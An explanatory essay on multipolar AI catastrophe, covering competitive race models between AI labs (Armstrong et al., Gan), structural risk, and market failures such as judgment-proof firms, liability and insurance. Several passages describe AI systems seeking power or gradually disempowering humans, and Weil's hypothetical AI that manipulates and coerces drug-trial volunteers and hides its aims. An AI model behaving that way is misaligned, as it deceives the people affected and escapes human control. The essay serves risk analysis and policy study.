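# Multipolar failure from competition in advanced AI, and the market failures behind it

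## What is a multipolar failure?

A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that results from the interaction of several powerful actors, even if none of them intended it. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), the actors are usually the companies that develop advanced AI, the states that back or regulate those companies, or the AI systems themselves. In an older and better-known scenario, by contrast, a single AI system, or a group that controls one, overpowers the rest of the world. The usual worry about multipolar failure is that competition pushes each actor to take risks, or to hand over control, in ways that none would choose if it could choose for everyone. Arms races and overfishing have the same structure on a smaller scale. Each navy or fishing fleet acts sensibly given what the others are doing, but all of them end up worse off. Most of the tools for studying multipolar failure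 come from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Counting the poles

A world is multipolar when several actors have comparable power and none can dictate to the others. It is unipolar when one actor can prevail over all the others. A coordinated outcome lies between these two: several actors remain, but an agreement or a rule limits what all of them do. The word "multipolar" does not imply disaster. The world has been multipolar for most of recorded history, often with bad results but without human extinction.

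Whether a world is multipolar depends on which actors one counts. If five companies were near the frontier of AI, three of them American and two Chinese, there would be five poles among developers and two among states. If the US government then merged the three American companies into a national project, the number of developers would fall to three, but there would still be two states. Suppose instead that one company were far ahead of everyone and rented copies of its model to a million customers as negotiators and traders. That world would be unipolar among developers, but it could be unipolar or multipolar among AI systems, depending on whether the copies pursued a common aim or separate ones.

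Authors differ on what they count when they call a scenario "multipolar." Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, uses the word for scenarios with several AI-enabled superpowers. *The polarity problem draft*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts AI systems. In its thought experiment, each new artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people across most intellectual work) has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. The essay compares a world where one such system defeats all others with a world where many coexist. With a single winner, people have a 10% chance of a friendly one. With ten systems whose values are independent of each other, the chance of at least one friendly system rises to about 65%, but the chance that all ten are friendly is one in ten billion. Whether the world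 with many systems is safer then depends on what a friendly minority could do for people among unfriendly rivals.

The technical name for the unipolar end of the scale is a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that spreads until everyone finds it in their own interest to follow and enforce it.

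That last case blurs the line between unipolar and coordinated outcomes. If rival developers and states followed a code thorough enough to steer all of world society, Bostrom would call the result a singleton, even though no one had conquered anyone. A treaty that only capped the size of AI training runs would fall far short of his definition. Its signatories would still compete over everything else, and they could cheat or withdraw. Coordinated and unipolar outcomes are worth distinguishing because a dominant developer's rivals would not have that choice.

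### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts of AI risk have tended to sort harms into misuse and accidents, according to the person or system that directly caused them. Misuse is using a system for a bad purpose, such as committing fraud with a faked voice. An accident happens when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that this scheme leaves out a great deal, and they added a third category, structural risk. This risk arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, or when existing incentives lead people to build and use the technology dangerously.

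Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn a series of defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

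Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit.

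One way to identify structural risk is to ask whether the danger would have dropped sharply if the person or system closest to the harm had behaved better. It should drop if the cause was simply an accident or misuse. If the cause is structural, the danger stays roughly the same, because the next person faces the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. The Uber crash gives a mixed result, because a more stubborn engineer might have prevented that death, but the next team would still have had the same reasons to switch off the brake.

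Structural risk is a wider category than multipolar failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include the erosion of privacy, and also markets that tend towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, which is nearly the opposite of a multipolar problem. Multipolar failure covers only the structural risks in which rivalry or interaction among powerful actors leads to catastrophic harm. One of their examples fits this definition. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to retaliate after a first strike. If AI let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the state being tracked would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to retaliate, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI could contribute to a war in this way even if no autonomous weapons were used.

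These categories overlap, so a single disaster can belong to more than one. Critch imagines two countries whose warning systems automatically retaliate with all-out force, until one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. This would ordinarily count as an accident, and better sensors would make it less likely. But the malfunction is fatal only because each country deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) similarly warns that reserving the term "structural risk" for risks where structural causes are especially important creates a category with vague boundaries.

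### One system or many

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned that nearly all humans could permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or to many. He thinks the number of systems is the wrong thing to focus on, though discussions of AI catastrophe sometimes assume that a single misaligned agent (an AI system whose objectives conflict with what people want) comes to dominate the world. He draws an analogy with chimpanzees, who have very little say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world. Similarly, many AI systems with comparable abilities could compete and bargain with each other while humans have very little say in the outcome.

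Carlsmith thinks the human position would be tenuous if basically all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in ways nobody intended and were also driving most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition depends on how many systems there are. If he is right, a convincing argument that no single system could ever seize control would rule out one route to catastrophe but leave the wider danger in place.

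His version still depends on AI systems with bad objectives, but a multipolar failure can happen without them. The railway schedules had no objectives at all, and the Uber engineers wanted their car to work. In these cases, sensible choices made separately combined to produce a bad outcome.

### Two labs and one prize

A small example with made-up numbers shows how that happens. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner, but worth nothing to either if a disaster comes first. Each lab can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one lab goes fast, it has an 80% chance of winning, and the risk is 20%. If both go fast, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk is 35%. A lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that no disaster happens, times 100.

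| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 47.5, B gets 47.5 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| **Lab A goes fast** | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 32.5, B gets 32.5 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 64 by going fast and 47.5 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 32.5 by going fast and 16 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both go fast and each gets 32.5, although each would have got 47.5 if both had been careful.

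Game theorists call this resting point a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. "Both careful" is not an equilibrium, since either lab could gain 16.5 by becoming less careful while the other stays careful. Good intentions and a shared understanding of the table are not enough to change this. Both labs can foresee the worse result, but neither can prevent it alone.

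An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so the actor doesn't take it into account. When A alone switches from careful to fast, A gains 16.5 and B loses 31.5, a combined loss of 15. Most of B's loss is a transfer to A, whose odds of winning rise at B's expense. The combined loss arises because the chance that the prize of 100 comes to nothing rises from 5% to 20%. A bears part of that added risk itself, because it has the most to lose if the prize disappears, but its better odds of winning more than make up for it.

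The table also omits everyone outside the two labs. Suppose a disaster would cost the rest of the world 10,000 on the same scale. When the labs move from both careful to both fast, their combined expected payoff falls by 30, while outsiders' expected loss rises by 3,000. Even with both labs careful, outsiders face an expected loss of 500 for a prize with an expected value of 95. A pact between the labs would therefore solve their problem but not the public's, because the labs would happily settle at a 5% risk when outsiders might well want them to stop.

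This trap may not fully apply to real developers, because it depends on the numbers, particularly the assumption that a lab loses only the prize in a disaster. If each lab counted disaster as a further loss to itself of more than 110, slightly more than the whole prize, being careful would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. Carlsmith makes a similar point about climate change, which he otherwise finds a useful comparison. An emitter's own share of the damage is usually small and delayed, whereas the people who decide to deploy a dangerous AI system might suffer severely and at once. However, any single decision to deploy may add only a little risk, and small risks accumulate across many actors.

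He also cautions against reading too much into abstract models. Pharmaceutical companies compete hard and profit from being first, but this has not produced a race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards from falling. The two-lab table shows that such a trap is possible and what it would consist of, but whether AI developers are in one is an empirical question.

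### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, cheap machine substitutes in these scenarios could push human wages below subsistence while the owners of capital collect all the income. In July 2014, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", an essay on competitions in which those who sacrifice some other value for an edge prosper and those who refuse die out. The survivors end up no further ahead of each other and worse off than before. *Moloch*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, calls this a bad Nash equilibrium. In 2021, Critch applied this kind of thinking to extinction and coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that keeps its direction whichever agents carry out its steps, as in his stories of an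 automated economy that slips out of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden crisis or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

### The field in late 2026

As of October 2026, advanced AI development is multipolar at the company level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models at or near the frontier, Meta and xAI train their own, and none of the five can dictate terms to the others. Among states, there are two large poles, the United States and China. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models trail the strongest closed ones, but they widen the field beyond the leading companies, because a developer that has released its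 parameters can no longer decide who uses them or with what precautions.

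## Why would rival developers accept more risk than any of them wants?

The two-lab example had made-up odds and only two options, careful or fast. A formal model can let competitors choose any degree of care, making it easier to see which features of a race make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first such model for AI.

### Teams that choose how safe to be

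In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

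A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, so a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that n teams all choose the same safety level, s, and one of them considers cutting its safety slightly. Each small unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se to the team, because the AI works only with probability s whoever builds it, so the expected gain per unit is se/μ. But cutting safety also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 1/n per unit. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If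 that formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. As in the two-lab example, neither team gains from this risk. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25, but would have had 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

By the same formula, halving enmity in this example makes both teams completely safe, while going from two teams to five at full enmity raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Doubling μ to 2 also makes two teams at full enmity completely safe, because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. When μ is close to 0, skipping precautions matters more than capability, and the teams take no precautions at all.

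Armstrong and colleagues think μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, depends mostly on the technology, so people can do little to change it except steer research towards approaches where recklessness gives less of an advantage. They see more hope in reducing enmity between teams, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### What rivals know about each other

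Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows every capability, the narrower the leader's lead over the second team, the more it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster when no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows them all.

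In this model, total ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but either of those two can be the more dangerous one. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. Under private knowledge, extra teams can either raise or lower the risk. They can lower it because only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a crowded race is seldom weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In the other two cases, extra teams never make the race safer.

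All of this assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the state with the better performance is only more likely to win. "Decisiveness" is their term for how much a small lead improves a state's odds. Races are usually safer when decisiveness is low, because cutting corners then does little to improve a state's chance of winning.

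Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. A state that can see its rival's capability may learn that the two are level and cut corners to get ahead, or it may learn that they are far apart, which gives both less reason to cut corners. In their main example, public knowledge becomes riskier at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 on the capability scale gives a 65% chance of winning.

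Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers argue that the United States might have taken fewer risks if it had known the real gap. By their account, though, the Soviet Union hoped that appearing far ahead would make the Americans give up, and it had the opposite effect. The story fits a model in which states that believe they are behind take risks, but it is weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose it as an illustration.

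They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs risky tests too, each state's own caution only partly protects it, because its rival can still cause the disaster. Both states then choose to be less careful.

### Labs that choose how fast to go

That last effect is central to a more recent model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), in which labs choose their speed. The model separates two reasons why each lab goes faster than it would like the whole industry to go.

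The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe, meaning a severe failure or loss of control of an AI system, wipes out every lab's payoff, whichever lab causes it.

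Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, and a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends more months with each dangerous model in use. Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", meaning the amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. Hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff period. When it is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe, so a total hazard of 0.12 corresponds to an 11% chance. A value of 1% means that a month's delay lowers the total by 0.01.

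In Gan's main scenario, the faster the labs are going, the more a month of delay is worth. A lab that starts fast will therefore slow down until it would gain no more from another month of delay than it would lose. Racing labs and labs under a common rule (one limit on development that binds every competitor) face the same dangers, but they lose very different amounts from a month's delay.

### The hurdle for one month of delay

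V is the safety value of a month's delay, and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its payoff that a lab loses by receiving it a month later. If a common rule delays every lab by a month, each lab loses r and gains V. Its chance of winning stays the same because its rivals are delayed too. The labs therefore do better with the delay whenever V is greater than r. Gan sets r at 0.25%, or 3% a year.

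If one lab out of N delays by a month on its own, only its own part of the danger shrinks, so the industry's total hazard falls by V/N. The other labs are safer too, but the lab that delays ignores that benefit. It still bears the full loss from waiting, so it delays only if V/N > r, or V > Nr. With three labs, the threshold for V rises from 0.25% to 0.75%.

Gan calls this uncounted risk to the other labs the hazard externality. Those labs can't avoid it by being careful themselves. Wioletta Dziuda, who has modelled a similar race with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Mattias Polborn, makes a related point in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

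A lab that delays alone also loses ground in the contest for commercial leadership, where one lab's odds can improve only if another's worsen. Gan sets the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, k, at 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

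If one of three evenly matched labs delays by a month, its chance of winning falls by k × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The effect on its expected payoff depends on p, the prize's share of the total value at stake for the industry. Gan sets p at 0.5, so half of a lab's expected payoff comes from its chance of winning the prize and half from a business it keeps whoever wins. Losing 1.7 points from a 33.3% chance reduces the first half by 5%, and therefore the whole payoff by 2.5%. For N evenly matched labs, the loss as a share of expected payoff is k(N − 1)p/N.

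A racing lab therefore delays only if V/N is greater than r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V > Nr + k(N − 1)p

With three labs, Nr is 0.75% and k(N − 1)p is 7.5%, so the hurdle for a lab acting alone is about 8.3%. That lab would turn down a month's delay that removed 5% of hazard, even though it would accept a rule imposing the same delay on everyone. Its hurdle when acting alone is 33 times its hurdle under the rule, although it cares just as much about catastrophe in both cases.

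### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table shows what happens to three labs at each hurdle. In the second row, each lab fully accounts for the hazard its own research adds but still competes for the prize. In the third, the prize no longer depends on speed. The 37 months in the second row is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and he reports the other outcomes.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
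|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing, with both forces** | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest only** | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule comes close to a pause in research. Smaller cuts lengthen the takeoff surprisingly little, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each stage. Cutting research from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best rule would give a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

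These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI systems safe, and gives the figures "for the sake of example". It also guesses that strict risk limits could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan uses this guess to work out how fast safety research makes AI systems safer. He presents the exercise as a scenario, not an estimate of the risk.

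The size of the contest term also comes from an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing on capability research. He calculates that a month of delay is worth 8.3% at that speed, then picks the value of k that would make a racing lab choose that share. Waiting costs and the hazard externality account for 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest. This can't show that real labs care that much about winning, only that if labs would really go that fast despite that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain it. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival dates, labs would spend about 8% of their computing on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

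### Dividing the blame

The chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The share of that gap due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, which accounts for 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 27 points, or 39%.

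The answers differ because the contest and the hazard externality strengthen each other. A racing lab that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from being paid sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning. Slowing down alone removes only a third of the hazard that a joint slowdown would, so V must be three times the combined gain before the lab will wait. The externality therefore triples the effect of the contest. Removing the contest first eliminates both the 2.5% and what the tripling added to it. Removing the externality first ends the tripling, so removing the contest afterwards has a much smaller effect.

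Gan also gives the average of the two orders, 65%, which is one conventional way to divide a joint effect. The table is probably more useful than any of these percentages for deciding what to do about the race, because it shows that removing either force alone would cut the risk by more than half.

The contest also matters less if the danger is lower. When Gan recalculates for a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7% and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. His claim that the contest explains most of the gap therefore holds only for someone who thinks the danger is high.

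### More labs, or more safety research

Adding a lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab's share of the hazard shrinks, so slowing down alone achieves less, and there is one more rival to win the prize from. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0%. The labs spend 11% of their computing on capability research, take about 28 months, and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6%, and the labs go as fast as the model allows, spending 95% of their computing on capability research and finishing in under 15 months. They face an 81% chance of catastrophe.

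These figures assume that a new lab adds no hazard of its own, so at any given speed the labs divide the same total among themselves. Gan also tried assuming that each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard. Labs may then slow down as more of them join, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

Requiring more safety research helps less than it first appears to, because racing labs respond by speeding up. The extra safety knowledge makes another month of delay less valuable to them. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would lower it to 4%.

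Gan calculates this offset in a related case, where safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. When he raises the productivity of safety research further, up to double the baseline, racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. More safety research is still clearly worthwhile in this model, since most of the benefit remains.

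This is also Gan's criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits, which could lower the risk by improving safety work, but it does not limit how fast labs go, so each lab still has about as much to gain from going faster as it had before.

### One careful lab

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The careful lab lowers everyone's risk but gives up much of its own chance of winning.

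In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Rivals don't respond when one lab holds back a little, but they slow down somewhat when it holds back a lot. They slow down only because the prize is so large. If it were smaller, they would speed up when one lab held back a little.

A pledge by all three labs would be unstable without enforcement. At the speed a common rule would set, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, but a lab acting alone needs 8.3% to justify waiting. Each lab would therefore gain by breaking the pledge while the others kept it.

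### Publishing everything at once

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, which, like a common rule, closes the gap in this model. Every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it makes them, so all the labs work from the same frontier. None of them can get ahead, and speed no longer affects who wins the prize.

A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. When a lab with a private frontier slows down, it bears the whole delay but removes only its own part of the industry's hazard. With a shared frontier and three labs, each lab supplies a third of the research that moves everyone forward, so a lab that cuts back gets a third of both the benefit and the delay of a joint slowdown. That is the same ratio of benefit to delay that the industry as a whole faces, so labs accept a delay whenever V is greater than r. They slow to the same pace as under a common rule,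 devoting an average of 0.06% of computing to capability research, compared with 0.33% if only the contest were removed.

This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but no team's capabilities change, so a team with a close rival has a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, publication gives every lab the same capabilities, so hurrying no longer gets a lab ahead.

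The AI Futures Project uses a similar mechanism in its proposal that companies devote a minimum share of their computing to safety research and publish the results. A company that used this computing for capability research instead would bear the full expense but share the benefit with every competitor, because it would have to publish what it found.

Real publication falls well short of the ideal. A lab that releases its findings late has a head start until then, which brings back part of the contest. Labs can also keep some research private and compete on that. Published findings reach foreign rivals too. Gan's model leaves this out, which is a serious omission for any government worried about another country catching up.

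### Where the model stops working

If the takeoff in Gan's scenario would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of k leads racing labs to settle on 50% research. A shorter takeoff spreads the same 75% risk over fewer months, so each extra month with a dangerous model in use adds more risk, and delay becomes less attractive. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spent 50% on research would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could than by matching them.

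Takeoffs this short are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of takeoff, as Gan reports them, run from 9 to 18 months. Labs could still race despite the failure. If k stays at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend 95% of their computing on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 77% to 79%.

If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past 50% research, even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, which would fall below that threshold. However, he thinks the figure for his model should be higher than general estimates, because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

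Gan's model also leaves out the choice that mattered most in Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, which let teams decide how careful to be. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing. He has to fix it because his labs' payoffs exclude revenue from customers. If the labs could choose, they would move all the computing that serves customers into safety, which no real company could afford to do. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. His common rule is the best one only for the labs, since it ignores losses to everyone else.

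Finally, each lab picks one research share at the start and keeps it, so no lab can reward a rival for slowing down or respond when one speeds up. The result can change if firms can react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their speed over time, and at intermediate levels of hazard there are equilibria in which both race and equilibria in which both slow down.

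## Which other market failures add to the danger?

Gan's common rule includes only the labs' own payoffs. Markets can leave out everyone else's payoffs for reasons that have little to do with rivalry, so even a developer with no competitors could take too much risk. Economists call such cases market failures, meaning that buyers and sellers each do the best they can for themselves but society ends up worse off than it needed to be.

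### Damage larger than the firm

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering releasing a model that adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. Society's expected loss is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, even if a court holds it fully liable, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. It will release the model for any expected gain above $10 billion, but if the gain is below $200 billion, society has a net loss.

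Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay a court's award "judgment-proof", and the resulting carelessness is known as the judgment-proof problem. It also affects which precautions a firm takes. Halving the chance of this disaster would be worth $100 billion to society and $5 billion to the firm. Halving the damage, to $10 trillion, would also be worth $100 billion to society but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way. The firm therefore has the least reason to pay for precautions that contain a disaster once it has started.

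Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is the usual way of making firms pay for harm to strangers. In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system would generally have to prove negligence, meaning the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

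Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. The developer would then have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful, so nobody would need to prove negligence. But the firm in the example would still have only $1 trillion to lose.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would address that limit by making firms pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, he would have courts add punitive damages for the risk the firm took. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Volunteers who suffer side effects can sue. But the episode also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and a similar system might have waited until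 it could do much more harm.

Whether this works depends on how common near misses are. In the example, a catastrophe would leave $19 trillion of damage unpaid. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could recover that amount by charging $19 billion for each one, which the firm could afford. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, courts would have to charge $1.9 trillion for each, nearly twice what the firm is worth. The scheme needs at least 19 near misses per catastrophe, and many more for larger disasters. If a catastrophe killed all 340 million or so Americans, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, it would need about 3,400.

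Weil accepts that his proposal would be a weak deterrent if near misses are rare. They may well be rare for the most worrying systems, since an AI that hides its aims until it can succeed gives little warning. A firm might also train away the small failures and leave the larger danger untouched. Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal. He replies that damages should depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

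The law would also have to change. US courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent exists for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislatures can announce a rule in advance, while courts have to wait for a case. If AI advances very quickly, the first cases may come too late to influence anyone. Even with a statute, a judge or jury would have to estimate in dollars the harm from a catastrophe that didn't occur.

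Heavier liability might also discourage useful work. Joshua Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Weil replies that liability would hold AI back only when the expected harm was close to the expected benefit, which is when society should want developers to hesitate. That is right if courts estimate the harm correctly, but if they overestimate it, liability will also block worthwhile systems.

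### What insurers will cover

Weil's third tool is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if it could find an affordable policy. The insurer would be a second, more cautious decision-maker, which could help if a firm's leaders underrate the danger or don't expect to be held liable for near misses.

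But insurers can run out of money too. If the firm in the example had to buy $2 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be $20 billion. Together with the $10 billion it already stands to lose, its expected cost would be $30 billion, still far less than the expected cost to society of $200 billion.

Some insurers have been cutting back cover for much smaller risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. A few specialists do offer cover, including Armilla, a Canadian start-up that began selling it through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from malfunctioning AI tools.

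These policies mostly cover ordinary business losses, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information. But a fault in one widely used model could lead thousands of policyholders to file claims at once, and insurers find such losses hard to spread. If the law required catastrophe cover and no insurer offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban. A government could avoid this by capping what developers owe, as the United States did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because it limits how much the firm can lose.

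Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on tort law to govern AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects that view but agrees that tort law cannot address some of the danger. His example is Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. If its release helped other developers catch up, and the leading labs responded by rushing out unsafe products, people harmed by those products could not plausibly sue Meta.

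### Who pays for safety research?

Even developers that expected to pay for all the harm they caused would probably spend too little on safety research, because safety knowledge is a public good. Once a finding is published, nobody can stop other labs from using it, and their use does not diminish it. Suppose a project would cost $60 million and reduce the expected losses of each of three labs by $30 million. The project is worth doing because the total benefit is $90 million, but no lab would pay $60 million to save itself $30 million, and each would be happy for another lab to do it.

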